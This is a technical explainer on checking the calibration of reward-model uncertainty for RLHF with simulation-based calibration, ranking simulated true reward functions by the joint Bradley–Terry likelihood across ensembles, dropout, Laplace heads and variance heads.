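# Testing reward-model uncertainty with the joint likelihood of the comparisons

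## What a reward model's uncertainty is and how a calibration check tests it

A reward model is a statistical model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train large language models. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The scores are partly guesswork because they rest on a limited number of human judgements, so several methods now attach an estimate of uncertainty to each score. These estimates can also be wrong. Statisticians test such estimates on simulated data, with a procedure called simulation-based calibration checking (SBC). In principle, SBC also works on a reward model, because a simple probability formula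 links rewards to judgements.

### Comparisons and their joint likelihood

Most reward models learn from comparisons, because annotators can say which of two responses is better much more easily than they can write an ideal one. A comparison is a recorded judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. Asked who the South African president is, the model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response.

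Getting from such choices to rewards takes an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that won, $y_l$ the response that lost, $r$ the reward function and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. At a margin of 0, each response is equally likely to win. At a margin of 1, the response with the higher reward wins 73% of the time, and at a margin of 2 it wins 88% of the time. The formula depends only on the margin, so adding 5 to every reward changes no probability. As Liu and colleagues point out, this means comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the scale.

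Now take $n$ comparisons, collected in a dataset $D$. If each choice depends only on its own margin, the probability of all of them together is the product of the separate probabilities. This is the joint likelihood of the reward function, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(D \mid r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma(m_i), \qquad m_i = r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})$$

Suppose a reward function gives three comparisons the margins 2, 1 and −0.5. The last margin is negative because the function scores the losing response higher. The three log-likelihood terms are −0.13, −0.31 and −0.97, which add up to −1.41 and give a joint likelihood of 0.24. A confident mistake lowers the sum much more, since a single comparison with a margin of −5 contributes −5.0. Ordinary training searches for the reward function with the highest sum and keeps only that one.

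### What the comparisons leave open

Many reward functions may have a joint likelihood almost as high as the maximum. Bayesian statistics keeps all of them and gives each a weight. The prior $p(r)$ is the distribution over reward functions before we see any comparisons $D$, and the posterior $p(r \mid D)$ is the distribution afterwards. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, $p(r \mid D) \propto p(r)\,p(D \mid r)$. *Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) treats this rule as the whole of Bayesian inference proper.

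In a small example, one prompt has two responses, A and B, and the margin of A over B can only be +1, 0 or −1, each with prior probability one third. Four people compare the responses, and three prefer A and one prefers B.

| Margin of A over B | Prior | Joint likelihood of the four comparisons | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.333 | 0.731³ × 0.269 = 0.105 | 0.578 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.5⁴ = 0.063 | 0.344 |
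| −1 | 0.333 | 0.269³ × 0.731 = 0.014 | 0.078 |

After four comparisons, there is still a 42% chance that A is no better than B. This is epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the reward function that more comparisons would reduce. With forty comparisons split thirty to ten, the posterior probability of +1 rises above 99%. But collecting more comparisons does not reduce the disagreement among people, who still prefer B in 27% of single comparisons when the margin is +1.

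Real reward models have far too many parameters for a table like this, so anyone who wants a posterior has to approximate it, for instance by training several reward models and looking at how much their scores differ. A method's stated posterior is the distribution over reward functions that it reports. The correct posterior is the one that Bayes' rule gives for the same prior and comparisons. The two can differ greatly, and researchers have not studied the gap much. *RewardUQ*, a 2026 comparison of such methods, found that most earlier work had picked a single method and gone straight to applications.

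One application is to stop a language model in training from exploiting errors in the reward model. During training, the language model drifts towards responses unlike those in the comparisons, where the scores are least reliable. Without an uncertainty signal, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) notes, training treats every score as equally reliable. The usual remedy is to lower uncertain rewards. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for a normal posterior with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, which is to train on $\mu - v/(2\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty that already holds the language model near its starting point. The other application is deciding which comparisons to buy. The reasoning is that an annotation budget goes further when spent on pairs whose margin has a large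 posterior variance. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used uncertainty to select responses for annotation and matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as a sixth of the annotated data. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), however, compared selection by uncertainty with random selection on equal budgets and found random selection hard to beat.

### Uninformative and miscalibrated uncertainty

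A stated posterior can be bad in two ways. It can be uninformative, meaning it does not respond to the comparisons. In the example, a method that still gives each margin one third after forty comparisons has this problem. It can also be miscalibrated, with the wrong width or the wrong centre. A method that puts 99% on +1 after three wins and one loss is too narrow. A method whose programmer swapped winners and losers puts 58% on −1 after the same comparisons, so its centre is wrong.

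The two failures also have different effects. If the stated posterior never changes, a rule that requests the comparison with the largest variance will request the same pair forever, since no number of answers reduces that variance. If the posterior does change but its variance is a quarter of what it should be, the penalty $v/(2\beta)$ is also a quarter of its proper size. Many developers replace $1/(2\beta)$ with a multiplier that they tune by hand, and Hahami and colleagues suspect that the tuning compensates for some of the miscalibration. A multiplier can correct a constant factor even if nobody has diagnosed the error, but it can't restore information from comparisons that the posterior never used.

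Even a good calibration test can miss one of the two faults, because a forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) showed this with a simulated weather service. On each of 10,000 occasions, the state of the atmosphere $\mu$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the observation is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and forecasts the second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always forecasts the long-run distribution of the observations, which has mean 0 and variance 2. For each occasion, Gneiting and his co-authors computed the probability that the forecast gave to values below the observed one. These probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 if a forecaster is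 calibrated, and they did so for both forecasters. The forecasters differ in sharpness, which is how concentrated their forecasts are, and a calibration histogram does not measure it.

The two-response example works the same way. Imagine many prompts whose true margins follow the prior, and a method whose stated posterior is always the prior. For every prompt, its predicted chance that A wins is the average of 0.731, 0.5 and 0.269, which is 50%. A does win half the time across all the prompts, so the prediction is calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone choose between A and B. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) makes this general complaint about forecasters who only ever quote the overall frequency. Such predictions lack what forecasters call resolution, which is roughly the extent to which cases with different forecasts turn out differently. *Miscalibrated AI improves human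 calibration* (2026) calculates that, for a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, always predicting 50% gives a resolution of 0, and the maximum is 0.25. In the example, even someone who knew every true margin would reach only 0.036, because single human choices are so noisy.

### Ranking a simulated truth

Checking a posterior requires knowing the true reward function, which nobody knows for real comparisons, so SBC uses simulated comparisons. A tester draws a reward function $r^*$ from the prior, treats it as the true one, and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to simulate the comparisons that people with those preferences would produce. The tester then runs the method on these comparisons exactly as on real ones and takes $M$ draws from its stated posterior, where each draw is one reward function sampled from that distribution. Finally, the tester checks where $r^*$ falls among the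 draws.

One such run settles very little. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, warn against judging software by whether it recovers a single known truth, and the example shows why. If the true margin is −1, three of four people will still prefer A about 6% of the time. The correct posterior then gives the truth a probability of only 8%, and a correct program looks broken. A broken program with a hugely inflated posterior might look fine. The remedy is to repeat the exercise with many truths from the prior, and to rely on a property that holds across all of them:

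$$p(r^*)\,p(D \mid r^*)\,p(r \mid D) = p(D)\,p(r^* \mid D)\,p(r \mid D)$$

The left side follows the order of the simulation, which draws the truth $r^*$, then the comparisons, then $r$ from the correct posterior. The right side is the same probability rewritten with Bayes' rule. Swapping $r^*$ and $r$ leaves the right side unchanged, so the truth and a posterior draw have the same distribution given the comparisons.

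If we simulate a million two-response prompts like the one in the example and keep only those where A won three of four comparisons, the true margin is +1 in about 58% of the remaining prompts, 0 in 34% and −1 in 8%. These are the posterior probabilities in the table.

To test this property, the tester picks a test quantity, which is any number computed from a reward function and possibly also from the comparisons, such as the margin on one particular pair. The tester computes it for the true reward function and for each of the $M$ draws. If the stated posterior is correct and the draws are independent, these $M+1$ values come from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to land in any position among them. Its rank is the number of draws whose test quantity lies below it, with ties broken at random. The rank therefore takes each value from 0 to $M$ with probability $1/(M+1)$.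 With nine draws, each of the ten possible ranks should turn up in a tenth of the simulations. If a histogram of the ranks is clearly not flat, there is an error in the stated posterior or in the code that simulated the comparisons.

A flat histogram is weaker evidence. A correct posterior gives flat ranks for every test quantity, but a wrong one can still give flat ranks for some, so whether the test catches an error depends heavily on which quantities are chosen. As Talts and colleagues stress, the test checks the computation, not whether the model fits reality. The simulated annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so the test cannot show whether real annotators do.

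### From quantiles to the joint likelihood

The idea goes back to Cook, Gelman and Rubin's *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles* (2006), which describes a way to find bugs in programs for Bayesian models. A simulated truth is itself a draw from the posterior, so its quantile among the program's draws should be uniform between 0 and 1. With only twenty simulated datasets and 5,000 draws per dataset, Cook, Gelman and Rubin caught a bug they had planted, in which the program used the total sample size instead of the size of one group.

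Their theorem holds only in the limit of infinitely many draws, which caused trouble in practice. Simpson (2018), in *better check yo self wreck yo self*, recalled that he and his colleagues kept getting bad results even on models they knew worked. A quantile from $M$ draws can take only $M+1$ values, including exactly 0 and 1, which the original test statistic cannot handle. Successive draws from common sampling algorithms also resemble one another. Talts and colleagues (2018), including Simpson, replaced the quantile with the rank, which is exactly uniform for any number of independent draws, and named the method simulation-based calibration.

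In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) added "checking" to the procedure's name because it measures miscalibration but doesn't repair it. The 2018 paper had argued from a related fact, that correct posteriors averaged over many simulated datasets equal the prior. Modrák and colleagues constructed wrong posteriors that satisfy this condition but fail SBC, and others that pass SBC but violate the condition, so the two are separate tests.

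In their larger change, Modrák and his co-authors let the test quantity depend on the data as well as the parameters. Earlier users had almost always ranked the truth by individual parameters alone. Cook and colleagues had conceded in 2006 that their method would miss a program that only samples from the prior, and later authors came to see this as a limit of the whole approach. Modrák's group found that ranking by the joint likelihood detects such a program after a handful of simulations.

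For a reward model, the log of the joint likelihood is a sum of log-logistic terms that training code already computes. The first question is whether ranking a simulated true reward function by this sum reveals when a reward model's uncertainty ignores the comparisons, as it does for the statisticians' posteriors. The second is which errors in the uncertainty's width and centre the ranking detects and which it misses.

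## Turning the stated uncertainty into reward functions that can be tested

The check ranks a simulated truth among draws, and every draw has to be a complete reward function. Most uncertainty methods return only a score and an error bar. *RewardUQ* puts the common methods into one form, in which each prompt $x$ and response $y$ gets a reward $r(x,y)$, an uncertainty $u(x,y)$ and the bounds

$$r(x,y) \pm \beta\,u(x,y)$$

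The developer chooses the positive multiplier $\beta$, which is unrelated to the penalty strength written with the same letter in Hahami and colleagues' rule. A tester can't compute a joint likelihood from these bounds, because that requires one definite reward for every response in the dataset. The tester therefore has to work back from the error bar to the distribution over reward functions it came from, if there is one.

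### Why error bars are not enough

Separate error bars don't show how the errors in different rewards are correlated. Suppose two similar responses each have a reward with standard deviation 1, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9. The variance of the margin is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so its standard deviation is 0.45. A tester who draws the two rewards independently gets a standard deviation of 1.41, about three times too wide. The joint likelihood depends only on margins, so this tester would report a fault that the method doesn't have.

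*RewardUQ*'s bounds on preference probabilities are wider still, because they compare one response's upper bound with the other's lower bound. With $\beta = 2$, they allow the margin in the example to move by 4 in either direction, while two standard deviations of the margin are only 0.9. Such wide bounds may be a sensible precaution for a single comparison, but they do not describe a posterior. To get a proper draw, the tester samples whatever the method randomises, usually some weights, and uses that same sample to score every response.

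Some methods don't define a distribution over reward functions, so there are no reward functions to sample and ranking by the joint likelihood doesn't apply. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, for example, the reward model learns quantiles of the reward from numerical scores. A calibration step then finds how many neighbouring quantile ranges an interval must join to cover, say, 90% of the scores in a held-out set. The guarantee is about how often rewards fall inside their intervals, which a tester can check by counting.

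### Ensembles

With an ensemble, the draws already exist, because each member is a reward function. The reported figures are the mean and standard deviation over the $K$ members:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y), \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y) - r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

*RewardUQ* includes two kinds of ensemble. In the one that takes less compute, a pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a vector, called an embedding, from which 20 small neural networks, called heads, each compute a reward. The other uses 8 LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. Each adapter leaves the language model's weight matrices unchanged and adds a small trainable correction to each matrix, so every member has its own embeddings as well.

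Ranks are coarser when the ensemble has fewer members. Twenty heads allow 21 ranks, and eight adapters allow nine. Hahami and colleagues describe ensembles of three to ten members as typical, and five members allow only six ranks. With five members, the truth will lie below all the draws in a sixth of the simulations even if the posterior is correct, so a tester needs many simulations to notice a moderate error.

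The five members themselves should be the draws, unless the application uses a normal distribution fitted to them. Taking a thousand draws from the fitted normal tests a different posterior. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance estimated from five members at about 71%. Even if the five members were perfect draws from a normal posterior, about 21% of truths would fall outside the central 90% of the fitted normal, when 10% should. If an application does use the fitted normal, for instance to compute a penalty, this error affects it and is worth testing.

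Developers usually interpret disagreement between ensemble members as epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), an early application to language models, measured this disagreement as the variance in the members' predicted probabilities that one summary beats another. On synthetic data, the variance predicted the model's errors moderately well, and did so better with larger ensembles. On real human data, using the variance to choose comparisons brought no significant improvement.

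Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the ensemble members are draws from a posterior. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) shows this with linear regression. If the members differ only in their random starting weights, they all minimise the same bowl-shaped loss and end at the same point, so the ensemble has no spread, however little data there is. Neural networks end at different points because their loss has many low points, but how far apart they end depends on the optimiser as well as the data.

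For linear regression, there is an exact remedy. Let the noise in the labels have variance $s^2$ and let each weight have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $s_0^2$. Member $k$ then minimises

$$\sum_{t}\frac{\big(\theta^\top x_t - y_t - \varepsilon_{t,k}\big)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{\|\theta - \tilde\theta_k\|^2}{2s_0^2}$$

where $\varepsilon_{t,k}$ is fresh noise with variance $s^2$ and $\tilde\theta_k$ is a fresh draw from the prior. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove that the resulting members are exact draws from the posterior.

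The heads in *RewardUQ* have the second ingredient but not the first. Each head minimises the average comparison loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{P}\|\theta_k - \theta_{k,\text{init}}\|^2$, where $P$ is the number of weights and $\theta_{k,\text{init}}$ is the head's random starting point. (Another term keeps rewards centred on zero.) This penalty keeps the heads apart by pulling them towards different starting points, but they are all trained on the same labels.

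Leaving out the label noise can make the ensemble's variance too small, as a case with one unknown number shows. If the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1 and there are nine observations, the correct posterior variance is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. A member without label noise settles at $(\sum_t y_t + \tilde\theta_k)/10$, whose variance across members is 1/100, a tenth of the correct figure. Fresh noise on the nine labels adds 9/100, which brings the variance to exactly 0.1. With 99 observations, the ensemble without noise has a hundredth of the correct variance.

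These ratios won't carry over to reward heads, which are nonlinear and have wins and losses as labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues also identify special cases where a well-tuned prior term is enough. Still, there's reason to suspect such an ensemble is too narrow where comparisons are plentiful. Some developers train each member on a resampled copy of the dataset, called a bootstrap sample, which has a similar effect to the label noise.

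### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. At scoring time, the program sets randomly selected entries of the embedding to zero, scores the responses, and repeats this with other entries. Each selection, called a mask, defines one reward function, provided the tester applies the same mask to every response. The number of possible masks is practically unlimited, though *RewardUQ* uses 20.

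The version in *RewardUQ* has no separate reward model. Its developers fit a language model $\pi_\theta$ directly to the comparisons, a technique called direct preference optimisation, and recover the reward from how far its probabilities have moved from those of the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha \log Z(x)$$

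Here $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. $Z(x)$ is infeasible to compute in practice, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from every margin and the joint likelihood can still be computed.

A linear head shows where the comparisons enter the spread. Let $\theta_j$ be the fitted weights, $d_j$ the difference between the two responses' embeddings in entry $j$, and $p$ the chance of zeroing an entry. With the usual rescaling of the surviving entries, the variance of the margin across masks is

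$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j \theta_j^2\, d_j^2$$

The comparisons affect the spread from dropout only through the fitted weights. If ten times as many comparisons led to the same weights, the spread would stay the same, while the variance of a correct posterior would shrink to roughly a tenth. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) cites earlier work that found dropout a poor approximation to a posterior. The spread is meant to represent epistemic uncertainty, but the developer sets much of its width in advance by choosing $p$.

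### The Bayesian linear head

The Bayesian linear head starts from an explicit posterior. The reward is $r(x,y) = \theta^\top z$, where $z$ is the embedding, and the weights $\theta$ have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$ each. The Bradley–Terry likelihood rules out an exact formula for the posterior, so the method uses the Laplace approximation. It finds the most probable weights $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ and places a normal distribution there, with a width that matches the curvature of the log posterior at that point:

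$$\theta \mid D \;\approx\; \mathcal N\big(\theta_{\text{MAP}},\, H^{-1}\big), \qquad H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\, d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I, \qquad h_i = \sigma(m_i)\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)$$

The matrix $H$ is the Hessian, $d_i$ is the winner's embedding minus the loser's, and $m_i = \theta_{\text{MAP}}^\top d_i$ is the fitted margin. For each draw, the tester samples one $\theta$ and scores every response with it. Draws take almost no compute, so the tester can make as many as they like. The stated uncertainty is epistemic, since $H$ grows with every informative comparison and the variance $H^{-1}$ shrinks.

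*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) computes the exact Hessian for a final layer of about 512 weights. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approximation to LoRA weights throughout the language model. It also replaces the network with a linear approximation around the fitted weights, so a tester must score the sampled weights with that linear version, because running them through the original network would test a different posterior. For robot-style control tasks, Zhou and Biyik keep a normal posterior over a few directions in weight space and can also sample as many reward models as they need.

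The weights $h_i$ measure how much information each comparison provides. The weight is 0.25 at a fitted margin of 0, 0.105 at a margin of 2, and 0.007 at a margin of 5, where the result was nearly certain in advance. The weights change whenever $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ does, so a developer who keeps buying comparisons and refitting has to recompute the whole sum each time.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use the weighted matrix in their theoretical algorithm and drop the weights in the practical one:

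$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I$$

A new comparison now adds one term and leaves the old ones unchanged. *RewardUQ* adopts this version for the same reason. Das and colleagues justify replacing $H$ with $V$ by an inequality, which implies that the variance from $H$ is at most $\kappa$ times the variance from $V$, where $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/h_i$. The bound is loose, since $\kappa$ is about 150 if margins can reach 5. But Das and colleagues wanted to choose which pair to ask about next, and multiplying every variance by the same constant doesn't change the order of the pairs.

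The factor does matter for a posterior. No weight exceeds 0.25, so dropping the weights makes each comparison count at least four times as much. Where the comparisons outweigh the prior, the stated variance is at most about a quarter of the weighted variance. A later section shows how this affects the ranks.

The matrix $V$ also contains no trace of who won. Swapping the winner and loser turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$, and $d_i d_i^\top$ stays the same. Given the embeddings, the width therefore depends on which pairs people compared and not on their answers. The practical algorithm of Das and colleagues could list every pair it will ever ask about before the first annotator answers. (If a developer has already trained the language model on the comparisons, the answers do influence the embeddings, and the width with them.)

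This may look like uncertainty that ignores the comparisons, but in linear regression with normal noise it is exactly right. The posterior covariance there, as Dwaracherla and colleagues write it out, is

$$\Big[\tfrac{1}{s_0^2} I + \tfrac{1}{s^2}\sum_t x_t x_t^\top\Big]^{-1}$$

when the noise variance is constant. The labels $y_t$ don't appear in it. They move the centre of the posterior, and the inputs alone determine its width.

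Logistic models such as Bradley–Terry differ because the labels influence the width through the fitted margins. Take a single unknown margin with a prior variance of 1 and ten comparisons of the same two responses:

| Result of ten comparisons | Centre | Variance with weights | Variance without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 wins, 5 losses | 0 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 10 wins, 0 losses | 1.63 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

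The unanimous result leaves more uncertainty about the size of the margin, because a margin of 2 and a margin of 3 both make ten wins likely. The unweighted variance doesn't reflect this difference and, more importantly, its value of 0.09 is far too small in both rows. The centre moves from 0 to 1.63, so the posterior still responds to the labels, and a width that doesn't depend on them is not proof of a fault.

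The formulas in *RewardUQ* also use different priors for the centre and the width. The centre minimises the *average* comparison loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, while the Hessian, which determines the width, adds $\lambda I$ to a *sum* over comparisons. Multiplying the centre's objective by the number of comparisons, $n$, shows that it implies a prior variance of $1/(n\lambda)$, while the width implies $1/\lambda$. With the roughly 62,000 comparisons of the UltraFeedback dataset and $\lambda = 0.01$, these variances are about 0.0016 and 100. A tester has to correct one of the formulas before drawing simulated truths, because no single prior fits both.

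### Heads that output a mean and a variance

Some reward models output two numbers for each response, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, treat the reward as normally distributed and average the Bradley–Terry probability over it:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \int \sigma(m)\;\mathcal N\big(m;\ \mu_1-\mu_2,\ s_1^2+s_2^2\big)\,dm$$

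Sampling each reward from its own normal distribution would repeat the mistake of treating the rewards as independent. The variance also may not represent epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) uses it to represent aleatoric uncertainty, the variation in people's choices that more comparisons don't reduce, and uses disagreement among several such models to represent epistemic uncertainty.

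In the two-response example from the previous section, the next answer has a variance of 0.237 after three wins for A and one for B. Of this, 0.022 comes from not knowing the margin and 0.215 from the unpredictability of a single choice at a known margin. The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula already includes the second part, so under that model, as *RewardUQ* points out, any uncertainty left in the reward function is epistemic.

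Sun and colleagues say their model captures both kinds of uncertainty. When they swapped winner and loser in a growing share of the training data, the reported uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell. A measure of disagreement should behave this way, but epistemic uncertainty need not. In the table above, the even split gives the *smaller* posterior variance. Their model also reported more uncertainty on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat, which does look epistemic. However, they measure uncertainty as the average overlap between one response's reward distribution and those of other responses. This measure mixes means with variances, and nobody can sample reward functions from it.

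Comparisons may not even determine the scale of the variance. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a version in which the first response wins with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by 100 changes no probability, so no number of comparisons can tell the two models apart. Fang and colleagues solve this with extra labels that record whether each response clears a low and a high quality threshold. In the formula of Sun and colleagues, the logistic function does set a scale, but a single pair says little about it. A margin of exactly 1 gives the first response a 73% chance, and so does a normally distributed margin with mean 2 and standard deviation 2.8.

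A single head of this kind therefore provides no draws for the check, but a tester can train several heads and treat each one's pair of functions, $\mu_k$ and $s_k$, as one draw. The joint likelihood must then use the averaged probability instead of the plain logistic function, both for the draws and for the simulated truth.

### How uncertainty comes to ignore the comparisons

An ensemble most easily loses the information in the comparisons when its members are held too close to their random starting weights. As $\lambda$ grows, the pull toward those weights outweighs the comparison loss, and in the limit the members are untrained networks. They still disagree with one another, so the error bars look reasonable, but the stated posterior is just the distribution of starting networks. A very low learning rate has the same effect. A member should keep its initial reward estimates for responses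 on which the comparisons have no bearing, but not for responses that people have compared many times.

Uncertainty estimates can also fail when the rewards are fine. A variance head may output the same number for every response, in which case subtracting a penalty based on that number lowers all rewards equally and leaves every margin unchanged. Sun and colleagues report something close to this for two competing methods, a five-member ensemble and a model with variance heads. Each method's average uncertainty was nearly the same across chat, mathematics, legal and foreign-language data. Averages over whole datasets could hide variation between responses, and the group was promoting its own alternative, so these results are a reason to test such methods but don't settle whether they work.

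Bugs can also make the width wrong. If a program adds up the Hessian batch by batch but mistakenly resets the sum each time, only the last batch counts. With 62,000 comparisons in batches of 64, the width is then close to that of the prior. A separate routine fits $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$, so the rewards are just as accurate and an accuracy score doesn't reveal the bug. A bad filter can do similar damage. *RewardUQ* removes comparisons in which the prompt and a response exceed 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and a mistyped limit could remove nearly all the comparisons without an error message.

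These failures produce different posteriors. If the members are stuck at their starting weights, the comparisons have no effect, and the posterior has the same centre and width as the prior. With the Hessian bug, the centre fits the comparisons well, but the width is far too large.

### Settling the multiplier before the test

The last decision is how to interpret $\beta$, which *RewardUQ* sets to 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, and to 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head. One reading is that $\beta$ affects only the reported bounds. The draws are then the ensemble members or the samples from $\mathcal N(\theta_{\text{MAP}}, H^{-1})$, and the test does not use $\beta$.

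Another reading takes the bounds themselves as the claim, for example as two standard deviations either side of the reward. The tester then has to rescale each draw $r_k$ around the mean $r$ until its spread agrees with the bounds:

$$r_k'(x,y) = r(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{2}\big(r_k(x,y) - r(x,y)\big)$$

The ensemble has $\beta = 2$, so its standard deviation stays the same. The linear head has $\beta = 0.5$, so its standard deviation falls to a quarter and its variance to a sixteenth. Dropping the Hessian's weights had already cut that variance to about a quarter or less, so the two changes together reduce it to about 1/64 or less. If the bounds stand for one standard deviation instead, the ensemble's variance is four times that of its members. The same trained model can therefore pass or fail depending on how we read the bounds.

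Whether to scale the spread $u$ by $\beta$ should depend on the application. A penalty computed from $u^2$ uses the unscaled spread, while a rule that acts when two intervals stop overlapping uses $\beta u$. Yang and colleagues subtract $k$ times the standard deviation or the variance from the reward, so their multiplier $k$ reflects how cautious the developer wants to be and does not change the posterior.

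The tester has to make this choice before looking at any ranks. If they adjust $\beta$ until the histogram is flat, they have calibrated one test quantity on one set of simulations, and the flat histogram is no longer evidence about the method. If the method includes choosing $\beta$ on held-out comparisons, the tester must choose $\beta$ again in every simulation, using only that simulation's data.

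## Running the check with simulated comparisons

No one appears to have published a study that runs SBC on a reward model. The closest work is Helzner (2026), *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, which models how reliably a decision maker picks the option with the highest expected utility. With two options, its choice rule has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula. Helzner checked the model with SBC and then fitted it to choices that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made about insurance claims and gambles. The check ranked individual parameters, and the model passed even though the choices carried little information about the decision maker's beliefs and utilities. A correct posterior stays wide when the data are uninformative, so the model was right to pass. But a posterior that ignored informative data could have passed the same check.

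Reward-model researchers already simulate annotators for other purposes. For example, *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) draws the true weights of three features from the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and simulates people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model. To turn such a simulation into SBC, researchers mostly need to add the ranking step and choose the settings carefully.

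### The steps for a linear head

The easiest case is a common design that *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes. The developer removes the last layer of a pretrained language model, attaches a linear head with weights $\theta$, and trains only the head. The check then runs as follows:

1. Take the $n$ pairs of responses in the real dataset and discard the annotators' answers. For each pair, store $a_i$, the embedding of the first response minus that of the second.
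2. Draw a true head $\theta^*$ from the prior, $\mathcal N(0, I/\lambda)$.
3. For each pair, let the first response win with probability $\sigma(\theta^{*\top} a_i)$. Record $w_i = 1$ if it wins and $w_i = -1$ if it loses.
4. Run the method under test on these simulated comparisons, including any tuning that is part of the method.
5. Take $M$ draws $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ from its stated posterior.
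6. Compute the joint log-likelihood of the simulated comparisons under the true head and under each draw. For a head $\theta$, the margins are $w_i\,\theta^\top a_i$.
7. Record the rank of the true head, which is the number of draws with a lower log-likelihood.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 until there are $S$ ranks, and test whether they are uniform on the integers from 0 to $M$.

The tester keeps the real pairs because the width of a posterior depends on which responses people compared.

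Step 6 scores the draws on the same comparisons that the method learned from. Machine-learning models are usually scored on held-out data, but held-out comparisons would invalidate this check. If the tester simulated fresh comparisons from $\theta^*$, the true head would tend to fit them better than the draws do, because it generated them and the method did not learn from them. The true head would then rank too high even if the posterior were correct.

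The check tests only the steps that are repeated in each simulation. If the developer had already trained the language model on the real comparisons, the embeddings reflect that training, and the result applies only to the head.

### Choosing the prior

The scale of the prior determines how often simulated annotators agree. *RewardUQ*'s linear head has two conflicting priors, with variances of about 100 and 0.0016. If the embedding differences have length 1, the margins have the same variances. Two simulated annotators judging the same pair then agree about 92% of the time under the wide prior and 50.02% of the time under the narrow one, which is barely above chance. A margin variance of 1 gives 59% agreement.

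The tester can compare these rates with the agreement among real annotators, if some of them judged the same pairs. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev, 2025) describes this kind of comparison as a prior pushforward check. The analyst picks an interpretable summary, decides which values are plausible, and checks whether the simulations produce them.

If no convenient prior gives realistic data, the tester can simulate from a rough one and discard the implausible datasets before refitting. The check remains valid because, as Modrák and colleagues show, a correct posterior gives uniform ranks within any group of simulated datasets selected using only the data. The tester can therefore filter on the agreement rate but not on the size of $\theta^*$. In practice, this only works if the rough prior produces a fair number of plausible datasets.

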